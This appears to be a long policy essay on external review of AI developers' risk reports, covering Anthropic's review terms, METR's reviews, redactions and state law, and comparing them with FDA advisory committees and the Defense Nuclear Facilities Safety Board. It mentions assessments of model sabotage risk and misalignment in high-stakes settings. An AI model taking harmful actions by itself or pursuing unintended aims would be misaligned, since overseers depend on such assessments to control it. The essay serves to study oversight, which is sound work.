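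The policy does not specify who pays. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Taking no payment avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but a reviewer that hopes for access next year still has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

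The NRC's commissioners choose the members of the reactor committee, and the company applying for a licence has no say. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, notes that experts have questioned the independence of AI evaluators because Anthropic and OpenAI select their own.

In a full review under the policy, Anthropic withholds passages from the reviewer only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not just because they are sensitive or might leak. It may divide the report among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one of them.

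These are generous terms for reading the report, but the report is Anthropic's account of its own evidence. Beyond that, the company expects only to spend "some time" answering reviewers' questions. The committee also relies on documents that other people wrote, but it has the NRC staff's evaluation as well as the applicant's analysis. An AI reviewer has only the developer's account unless it gets access to the underlying data.

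The formal review also starts after Anthropic's executives have made the final decision on any plans to develop or release models. Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and make that decision. Anthropic next sends the report to the board and the Trust, and within a week to the external reviewer, who has 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may later make this a requirement.

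### Whether the review becomes public

In its policy, Anthropic promises to ask the reviewer to record its findings in "a written report that is made public". Reviewers must leave out confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but otherwise "will not be restricted in what they can publish", including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review.

Reviewers also assess what Anthropic has removed from its public risk report. They consider whether the company's reasons for the removals are sound, whether it weighed them fairly against the public interest, and whether any of the missing material matters to their disagreements with the company. The committee has no comparable task, though it must keep commercial secrets out of its own letters.

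Under these terms the public can read what the reviewer wrote instead of relying on Anthropic's summary. But the terms apply only to a full review, and the Trust may ask for a private one. Anthropic can also change the terms if its board approves after consulting the Trust and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. One of those revisions gave the Trust its powers over outside review, so amendments do not always weaken the policy. Still, the commitment is closer to the committee's bylaws than to section 182b, which only Congress can repeal.

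Under the policy, reviewers are supposed to recommend ways to reduce risk, but Anthropic does not have to accept the recommendations, explain why it rejects them or reply to the review at all.

### METR's first reviews

METR began with a trial run, its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other material.

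The next review covered the same risk in Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would help in places. METR reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later one.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating R&D. METR (2026) published both the original review and an update in May, again expecting Anthropic to revise the public report.

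A revised report is a kind of reply, and may be more useful than a polite letter. But readers have to compare versions to find out what the company accepted, and the company does not have to explain why it left something unchanged. METR made the comparison easier by publishing both of its reviews in each case, with an appendix on how they differed.

### METR's review of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models as they stood on 15 July, including at least one unreleased model. METR reviewed two sections on different terms.

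One section of Anthropic's risk report covered misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The section ran to more than 60 pages and included Claude's assessment of the company's analysis. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on the internal version of the report.

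Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company and kept all its conclusions. This is reassuring in this case, but the power to veto can still influence what a reviewer writes. Published reviews are also poor evidence of how often a company uses its veto, because a vetoed review would not appear.

METR's review of the section on automated R&D was much more thorough. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In those 11 weeks it studied data on training, computing power and unreleased models, interviewed staff, and read the private version of the risk report. It published its findings on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the report covered.

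In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's most important conclusion about the July models, that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR had far more evidence for its opinion than an outside reader could have had.

METR disagreed with Anthropic on two points. It thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". According to KSL, it also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

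The second disagreement was partly about how to describe the speed-up from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up, but one below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

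Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but readers could not tell from it that the estimate was close to two, or that the company thought the true figure might be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because the policy also uses a factor of two to define dramatic acceleration, which helps decide whether outside review is compulsory. If Anthropic puts its estimate just below two, it can conclude that its models are not "highly capable" and that it does not need a reviewer. METR was already working there under a separate agreement. Without that agreement, the public would have had only Anthropic's word on whether it had crossed the threshold.

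METR published a second document on the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It covers newer models and a later date, so it cannot show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July. Its findings, as Infobae summarised them, can still be set against the policy's test:

| Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration | What METR found for October 2026 |
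|---|---|
| Progress at twice the normal rate | About twice the earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times |
| Also twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly | METR compared October with March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow |
| Automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase | About 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, though this estimate is very uncertain |
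| The trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration | No sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but METR had little confidence in this |

Based on these figures, Anthropic may well have met the test by October, but the comparison with earlier progress leaves room for doubt. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the company had probably crossed the threshold but did not present this as METR's formal finding.

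METR's access also changed the estimate. Anthropic's published documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and the same kind of calculation gave 1.9 with data on unreleased models. In informal polls, Anthropic employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

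Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both documents. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR could also state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted from the assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

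METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions a more serious problem, because other experts might reasonably have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. Readers could more easily have relied on METR's account if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction. Brinsa notes that METR attributed its main estimate to "most" of the staff who worked on the assessment. Members of the reactor committee who disagree can attach their reasons to the committee's letter under their own names.

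Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on X the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had been completely free to reach them. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision. He promised a report in the coming weeks on Anthropic's own view of the acceleration and where the company stood against its policy.

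This was faster than any of the NRC's replies in 2010, which took at least 22 days. But McCandlish did not address METR's finding that the public August report had understated the acceleration. When the NRC staff disagreed with the committee over filtered vents in 2012, they answered each of its four recommendations. Anthropic was not obliged to do the same, so McCandlish could choose which points to discuss.

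### Reviewers inside the company

In September 2026, while METR was working on its assessment, Anthropic committed to stronger outside evaluation. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from this arrangement, so its heavy redactions do not show how the new terms will work.

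CNA reported that six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR may challenge those redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

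Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Evaluator needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second level |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, was at the first level while it reviewed the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Security is a good reason to limit what a new evaluator can see, but a weaker reason to require approval for everything the evaluator publishes, because redaction could remove the dangerous details.

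These terms came out of a dispute. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. According to a person familiar with the talks, Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose any redactions and limits on access.

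The committee's terms differ from each of Anthropic's arrangements:

| | Committee's report on a reactor application | Full review under Anthropic's policy | METR's R&D review, November 2026 | METR's embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An application, by law | Anthropic's judgment on two conditions | An agreement | An agreement |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The Commission | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Anthropic invited METR | Anthropic |
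| What the reviewer sees | The application and the NRC staff's evaluation | The risk report, almost unredacted | The private report, internal data and interviews | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see |
| Who can restrict publication | Nobody, except to protect classified material | Anthropic, through confidentiality obligations | Anthropic, for any non-public information | Anthropic, through narrow redactions |
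| Promise to publish | Statute | Company policy | METR published it | Anthropic's announcement |
| Duty to reply | None | None | None | None announced |

None of these arrangements requires a reply, so the committee's licensing reports are no better protected than METR's reviews in this respect. The committee's main advantages are that the body under review does not decide whether a review happens and cannot remove passages it would prefer to keep private.

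OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made weaker promises in their 2025 frameworks. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI agreed to work with outside testers when it judged that a release warranted it and suitable testers were available. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 contained no general commitment to have an outsider review the company's whole risk assessment and publish the result.

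Both companies have nevertheless taken part in outside reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Companies can therefore sometimes protect their secrets without removing the evidence behind a review, though much may depend on what is being reviewed.

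### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to publish the evaluators' own findings or send them to the state. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full text for five years.

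SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it, but California may have no power to enforce Anthropic's promises about outside review. Those promises are in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026, and by most accounts it now follows California's approach closely, so the public would again see only the developer's summary. Illinois's SB 315 is due to introduce outside audits in 2028. Compulsory audits would mean developers could no longer choose whether to be reviewed, but the public would learn much less from a company's summary of an audit than from the auditor's own report.

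The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI does more to get a reviewer's own words to an authority. Developers that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, along with any available reports from independent evaluators that confidentiality obligations allow them to share. The public may get a summary of the developer's report. Developers can decline to sign, but the EU's AI Act still binds them.

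Anthropic has recommended going further. Its Responsible Scaling Policy suggests that the best long-term arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is adequate. A body with those powers would resemble the NRC more than its advisory committee, because it would make the decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for AI legislation and lists voluntary steps the company has taken towards them. Until Congress or a state acts on such proposals, the public's view of the risks will depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly welcomed risk reports but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

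### Secrecy in AI reviews

AI developers have stronger reasons for secrecy than the AEC had when it withheld the Fermi letter. The AEC had already given its advisers' conclusions to the company that wanted to build the reactor. An AI reviewer may handle information that a competitor or an attacker could use immediately.

Anthropic argues that some of the evidence could help malicious actors. Giving reviewers access also creates another place it could leak from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believed that nobody had obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. These incidents support strict rules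 on how reviewers store information, but they have little bearing on whether reviewers should publish conclusions that contain no secrets.

Details of computing power and training methods are valuable trade secrets, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its assessment. The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish also argued on safety grounds that if Anthropic revealed what was speeding up its research, competitors could copy it, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

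His argument is good for a description of a new training method but much weaker for the overall rate of acceleration, because a company that knows a competitor is moving about twice as fast still doesn't know how to do the same. The argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic could not have told the public in August that its central estimate was just under two and that the true figure might be higher.

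People may write more candidly when they do not expect publication. Anthropic was more open about its uncertainty in the private August report, which gives this argument some support. But secrecy also meant that the public got the more confident version. A reviewer who can read both versions can tell the public when they differ, as METR did. Private interviews with staff, which METR had asked for, could protect individuals without hiding the reviewer's conclusions.

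AI models change much faster than reactor designs, so a slow review may describe systems that the developer has already replaced. Anthropic's policy allows 30 days for a full review, but METR needed 11 weeks for its study of automated R&D. By the time METR reported on the July models, Anthropic had more capable ones. In a shorter review, however, METR might not have had time to examine the unreleased models that led it to raise its estimate. A reviewer could instead publish a brief opinion early and a fuller study later. The early opinion would fit well in the policy's off-cycle analyses of new models, though the policy does not currently require one there.

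Reactor reviews have had to deal with commercial secrets too. In the NuScale case, the committee and the staff explained the physical problem without relying on the company's secret figures, so outsiders could follow the argument about boron. METR's table of redacted evidence serves a similar purpose, though readers learn less about the reasoning from it.

The reviewer could publish its conclusions and as much of its reasoning as possible, and put the rest in a confidential annex. It would give the complete version to a public authority that could check whether each redaction was justified. The NRC already has the unredacted documents when an applicant claims that something is a trade secret. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic decided what to remove, and METR could tell the public that evidence was missing but could not publish that evidence.

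## Drug advisory committees and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Most of the evidence about the reactor committee comes from individual cases, and in several of them other pressures could have produced the same result. Two other American bodies are useful comparisons. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medicines, has committees of outside experts that vote in public. They vote often enough for researchers to measure how frequently the agency agrees with them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises the Secretary of Energy on the safety of nuclear weapons sites, and the Secretary must answer its recommendations in writing.

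### Counting votes on drugs

FDA drug advisory committees consist mainly of medical and scientific experts, with some members who represent patients, consumers or industry. They usually vote on a specific question, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The law requires their meetings to be open except in rare circumstances. The FDA may reject their advice.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared one vote from each of 376 voting meetings on medical products, held from 2008 to 2015, with the FDA's later action. The agency departed from the committee's advice 22% of the time. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA was more restrictive than its advisers in 62 of these cases and less restrictive in 21.

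*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers only prescription drugs. It uses the minutes of 409 advisory committee meetings from 2010 to 2021, which included 298 votes that could be compared with an FDA decision. By November 2022 the FDA had acted in line with 262 of those votes, or 88%.

The two studies seem to disagree about which side is more cautious. Zhang and her colleagues found that the FDA was usually stricter than its advisers, while Daval and colleagues found that it was more willing to approve drugs. Much of the difference comes from how long the researchers waited before checking what the FDA had done, as Daval's figures for new drugs show:

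| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a positive vote | 127 of 149 | 142 of 147 |
| Approved after a negative vote | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |
| Overall agreement | 86% | 88% |

The second column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced. The FDA was stricter than the committees in 22 of the 30 disagreements after one year, but more lenient in 20 of the 25 by November 2022. The overall rate of disagreement hardly changed, so it does not show this reversal.

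A negative vote therefore often comes before a delay rather than a permanent refusal. Among drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. In that time a company may complete another trial, so a late approval does not necessarily mean the FDA overruled its advisers. But the agency seldom asked the committee about the new evidence, bringing back only eight drugs for a second vote. Six had failed the first time, all eight passed the second time, and the FDA approved them all.

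The results on safety measures, such as new warnings, are less consistent. In the earlier study, the FDA departed from 13 of 27 votes, and in 12 of those cases it had not taken the recommended action within a year. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA agreed with 23 of 26 safety votes, but they covered different years, left out medical devices and allowed the agency more time to act. Neither figure therefore establishes the FDA's normal rate of agreement on safety.

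### Why agreement is not influence

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate of agreement. The committee may persuade the FDA, it may predict what the FDA would have done anyway, or the FDA may organise the committee to favour the decision it wants. The rate alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Suppose companies apply to sell 100 new drugs. The evidence is clearly good for 60, clearly poor for 30 and uncertain for ten. The agency and its committee both favour the 60 and oppose the 30. They judge the ten uncertain drugs separately and happen to agree on five. On the other five, one agency might ignore the committee's votes, while another might adopt the committee's view on three.

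| | Agency ignores the votes | Agency gives way three times |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement if it refers all 100 drugs | 95% | 98% |
| Agreement if it refers only the uncertain ten | 50% | 80% |
| Decisions the committee changed | 0 | 3 |

An agency that ignores its committee can still agree with it 95% of the time, because both review the same evidence. The agreement rate depends much more on which drugs the agency refers than on the committee's influence. If the rate falls, the agency may be giving the advice less weight, or it may be referring harder cases.

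This is a practical problem because the FDA has wide discretion over which drugs it refers to advisory committees. Daval and colleagues cite earlier research showing that committees reviewed over half of new drugs before approval in 2010 but only 6% in 2021. Agreement between the FDA and its advisers on that 6% does not show what the advisers would have said about the rest.

Zhang and her colleagues found more disagreement between the FDA and a committee when the committee was divided. The FDA may defer to strong majorities, or a close vote may reflect evidence that careful readers could interpret differently. They found no link between disagreement and media coverage, statements by public speakers or members' conflicts of interest.

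The choice of members also complicates the comparison. In *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined 88 meetings and found that half the voters were temporary members who had joined for a particular meeting. The FDA's decision matched the temporary members' majority in 77 meetings and the permanent members' in 71, a difference that could be due to chance. There is therefore little sign that temporary members bring the votes closer to the agency's view, though the study could not test why they were chosen.

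To measure influence, researchers would need to know what the agency intended before it heard the advice. The reactor committee's record documents this better than the larger FDA dataset does. In the NuScale review, for example, the staff had written down their conclusions before the committee raised the boron problem.

### The vote on camizestrant

The FDA's decision on camizestrant, a breast cancer pill from AstraZeneca, shows how much a simple count can leave out. Some tumours develop a mutation that makes standard hormone treatment less effective. Doctors can detect it in the blood before a scan shows the cancer growing. In AstraZeneca's trial of 315 patients, some switched to camizestrant as soon as the mutation appeared, while others stayed on their existing treatment. The disease took a median of 16.0 months to progress in those who switched and 9.2 months in those who did not, according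 to the Los Angeles Times' *Camizestrant Approved on ESR1 Blood Test* (2026).

Before the committee met, the FDA's reviewers pointed out that the trial had not compared switching early with the usual practice of switching once a scan showed progression. On 30 April 2026 the committee voted 6–3 against the drug. BioSpace's *AstraZeneca’s SERD pill overcomes adcomm defeat to win FDA nod* reported that Stanley Lipkowitz of the National Cancer Institute said he would have voted yes if the drug had helped patients live longer.

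The FDA then asked AstraZeneca for more analyses and postponed its decision, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA delays ruling on AstraZeneca’s breast cancer drug after negative adcomm vote*. On 4 September it granted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an early measure of benefit. The agency required further studies because nobody had yet confirmed that switching early gives patients a meaningful benefit (FDA, 2026).

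The FDA accepted the committee's main doubt and required studies to resolve it, though a researcher counting votes would record a disagreement. The committee may have caused the delay and strengthened the case for the studies, or the FDA may have planned both because its own reviewers had raised the doubt first. Publication at least lets outsiders see the reviewers' objection, the committee members' reasons and the final decision, and judge whether waiting would have been wiser.

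### Fewer meetings in 2025 and 2026

The FDA held only seven advisory committee meetings in 2025 and went against three of the votes, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs after negative votes and rejected one after a positive vote. The FDA went against 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024, by the same count.

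Seven votes are too few to establish a change. If the FDA still had a 16% chance of departing from each vote, independently of the others, it would depart from three or more out of seven about 9% of the time. The fall in the number of meetings is better evidence, since it continues a decline that Daval and colleagues traced from 50 meetings in 2012 to 18 in 2021. (Jefferies counts more narrowly and has only five for 2020, where Daval and colleagues have 18.)

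In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering ending meetings on individual drugs. He called them redundant and a lot of work for the company and the agency, a complaint that critics of the reactor committee had also made. He later appeared to soften his position, and he resigned in November. McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* reports that no committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and the meeting on 30 April 2026. Consultants quoted in the article also blamed the gap on changes of leadership, staff shortages and stricter limits on advisers with ties to industry.

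*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, interprets Daval's figures as evidence that the FDA, to protect its reputation, avoids calling a committee back before a controversial reversal. That is possible, but the figures show only how often the FDA consulted its advisers, and Daval and colleagues also considered cost and the pandemic as reasons for the decline.

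Whatever the reason, the FDA could stop these meetings for nine months without asking Congress, but Section 182b does not let the NRC do the same for meetings on reactor applications.

The FDA can also seek public advice in other ways, such as the two "expert panels" it held in summer 2025 on antidepressants in pregnancy and hormone treatment for menopause. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research nonprofit, told BioSpace that the organisers did not seem to want "any real difference of opinion". In July 2026 a formal committee narrowly supported wider use of four peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people take for their supposed health benefits. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) described the evidence as thin and the vote as a victory for the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest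 beforehand, according to *This Week at FDA*, a drug regulation newsletter from RAPS. If the FDA follows such a vote, it will count as agreeing with its committee, even if the agency's leaders wanted that outcome before the vote.

By then the committees were meeting more regularly again, and on 30 September FDA (2026) announced a national campaign to recruit members.

### A recommendation the Secretary must answer

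Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise the Secretary of Energy on safety at the Department of Energy's weapons sites. The Secretary both operates and regulates these sites, according to DNFSB's *Enabling Legislation* (2016). The AEC's double role had caused a similar problem. The Board chooses which problems need a recommendation, so the Secretary cannot avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it.

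The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. At least 30 days before making a recommendation, the Board sends the Secretary a draft with its findings and data. The Secretary may comment.
2. The Board publishes the final recommendation and any related correspondence from the Secretary, and the public has 30 days to comment.
3. Within 45 days of publication, the Secretary must accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, and describe what the department will do. The Board can allow up to 45 more days. The Secretary must publish the response.
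4. If the Secretary rejects any part, the Board must reaffirm or revise its recommendation. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and send them to Congress.
5. For anything the Secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to write a plan, with a possible 45-day extension, and normally a year to complete the work.

The Secretary can still decline to act because of cost or the needs of the weapons stockpile, but must report the decision to the president and Congress. The president decides when a threat to the public is imminent or severe. Classified material and certain other sensitive nuclear information stay secret.

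This duty is much stronger than the one the reactor committee has had since 1981, which covers only its proposals for new rules. The process is also slow. If the Secretary uses every extension, about 20 months can pass between publication and the end of the work, not counting the time the Board takes to reconsider.

The later steps were used for Recommendation 2020-1, in which the Board advised the department against going ahead with proposed changes to its nuclear safety rules. On 27 April 2020 the department asked for another 45 days to reply, and the Board agreed the next day (Leone, 2020, *DNFSB Gives Energy Dept. More Time to Reply to Recommendation*). A report to Congress dated October 2021 gave the Secretary's final decision and reasons. It cited the provision that applies only when a Secretary has rejected at least part of a recommendation (Department of Energy, 2021).

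About 18 months passed between the extension and that report, and the presidency changed hands in that time. The law sets no deadline for the Board to reconsider, so the Board may have caused some of the delay. The procedure did secure a second decision, with reasons, after the Secretary's rejection. When the NRC staff disagreed with the reactor committee about boron in NuScale's reactor design, the committee could write again, but nobody at the NRC had to reconsider.

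The Board has sometimes had to insist on a clear reply. In 2019 it told the department to formally accept or reject its advice on safety at Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019). The statute gave the Board firm grounds to demand this.

A reply does not guarantee action, however. In 2024 the Board wrote to the Secretary about faults under an underground laboratory in Nevada, where researchers combine high explosives with nuclear material in experiments designed not to start a chain reaction. The Board's engineers worried that an earthquake could topple equipment onto an experiment and set off the explosives. The department replied that December that it planned to investigate the faults. In April 2026 the Board said nothing substantive had followed, according to Nuclear Power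 Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026). The Board appears to have raised the issue in an ordinary letter, so the accept-or-reject procedure would not apply.

Congress also wanted to know whether the Board's work made the sites safer. The Board must report each year on the improvements its work has brought about and the problems that remain, and the department must send its own account. Congress can compare the two, but each body is partly assessing itself. Counting accepted recommendations would not be a reliable measure of safety either, because the Secretary sees every draft. The Board can drop a point it expects the Secretary to reject, which would raise the acceptance rate without making the sites safer.

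The duty to answer the Board's recommendations was still law in 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *Board recommendations*. But under the 2016 text, the Board needs three members for a quorum, and fewer than three may only hold hearings. Like the reactor committee, the Board therefore depends on someone appointing its members.

### Does publicity make advisers less candid?

The AEC argued in 1956 that advisers would be less frank if outsiders could read their advice, and most of the committee's members opposed regular disclosure. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

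McKinsey's *FDA advisory committee outcomes*, a study of drug committees, comes closest to offering support. It suggests that one or two influential members may sway the others, and that voting aloud in turn could strengthen the effect, but McKinsey did not test this by comparing voting methods. Following a respected colleague is also different from hiding an opinion because the public is listening, and it might happen in a private meeting too.

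Some advisers do disagree openly. The acting chair of the cancer committee, Neil Vasan, was in the minority that supported camizestrant. In the NuScale debate, members of the reactor committee argued publicly about whether a colleague was exaggerating the danger. Zhang told Brennan that her team's count of votes missed the hesitation members expressed in discussion, so at least some members will voice doubts in public. These cases can't show what other members kept to themselves. A proper test would compare public votes with secret ballots by similar panels on the same evidence.

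The defence board's procedure protects private discussion more narrowly. The department must give the Board access to its information, but the Board may not publish anything the law protects, including records of the department's internal deliberations. The Board must still publish its own recommendation. Officials can therefore speak fairly freely while working out a position, and the public can read the advice. However, outsiders may not learn what the Board removed from a draft, just as they could not learn in 1966 that the reactor committee had agreed to hold back its letter on meltdowns.
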